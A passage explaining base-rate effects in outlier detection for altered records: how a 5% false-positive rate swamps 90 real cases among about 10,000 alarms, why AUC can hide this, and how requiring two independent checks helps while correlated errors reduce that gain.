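- Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 1 in 112.

An outlier test that flags 5% of genuine records would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms in a million records. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. AUC can hide this problem because it averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no operator could tolerate.

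Acting only when two checks both raise an alarm can help. If each has the same error rates as before and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 81 of the altered records and wrongly flag about 100 others, so 45% of the alarms are real. In practice, the errors are probably related. Most checks that compare people with earlier applicants would flag the applicant who earns $30,000 and asks for $25,000, so there would be more than 100 false alarms, many of them for the same kinds of customer.
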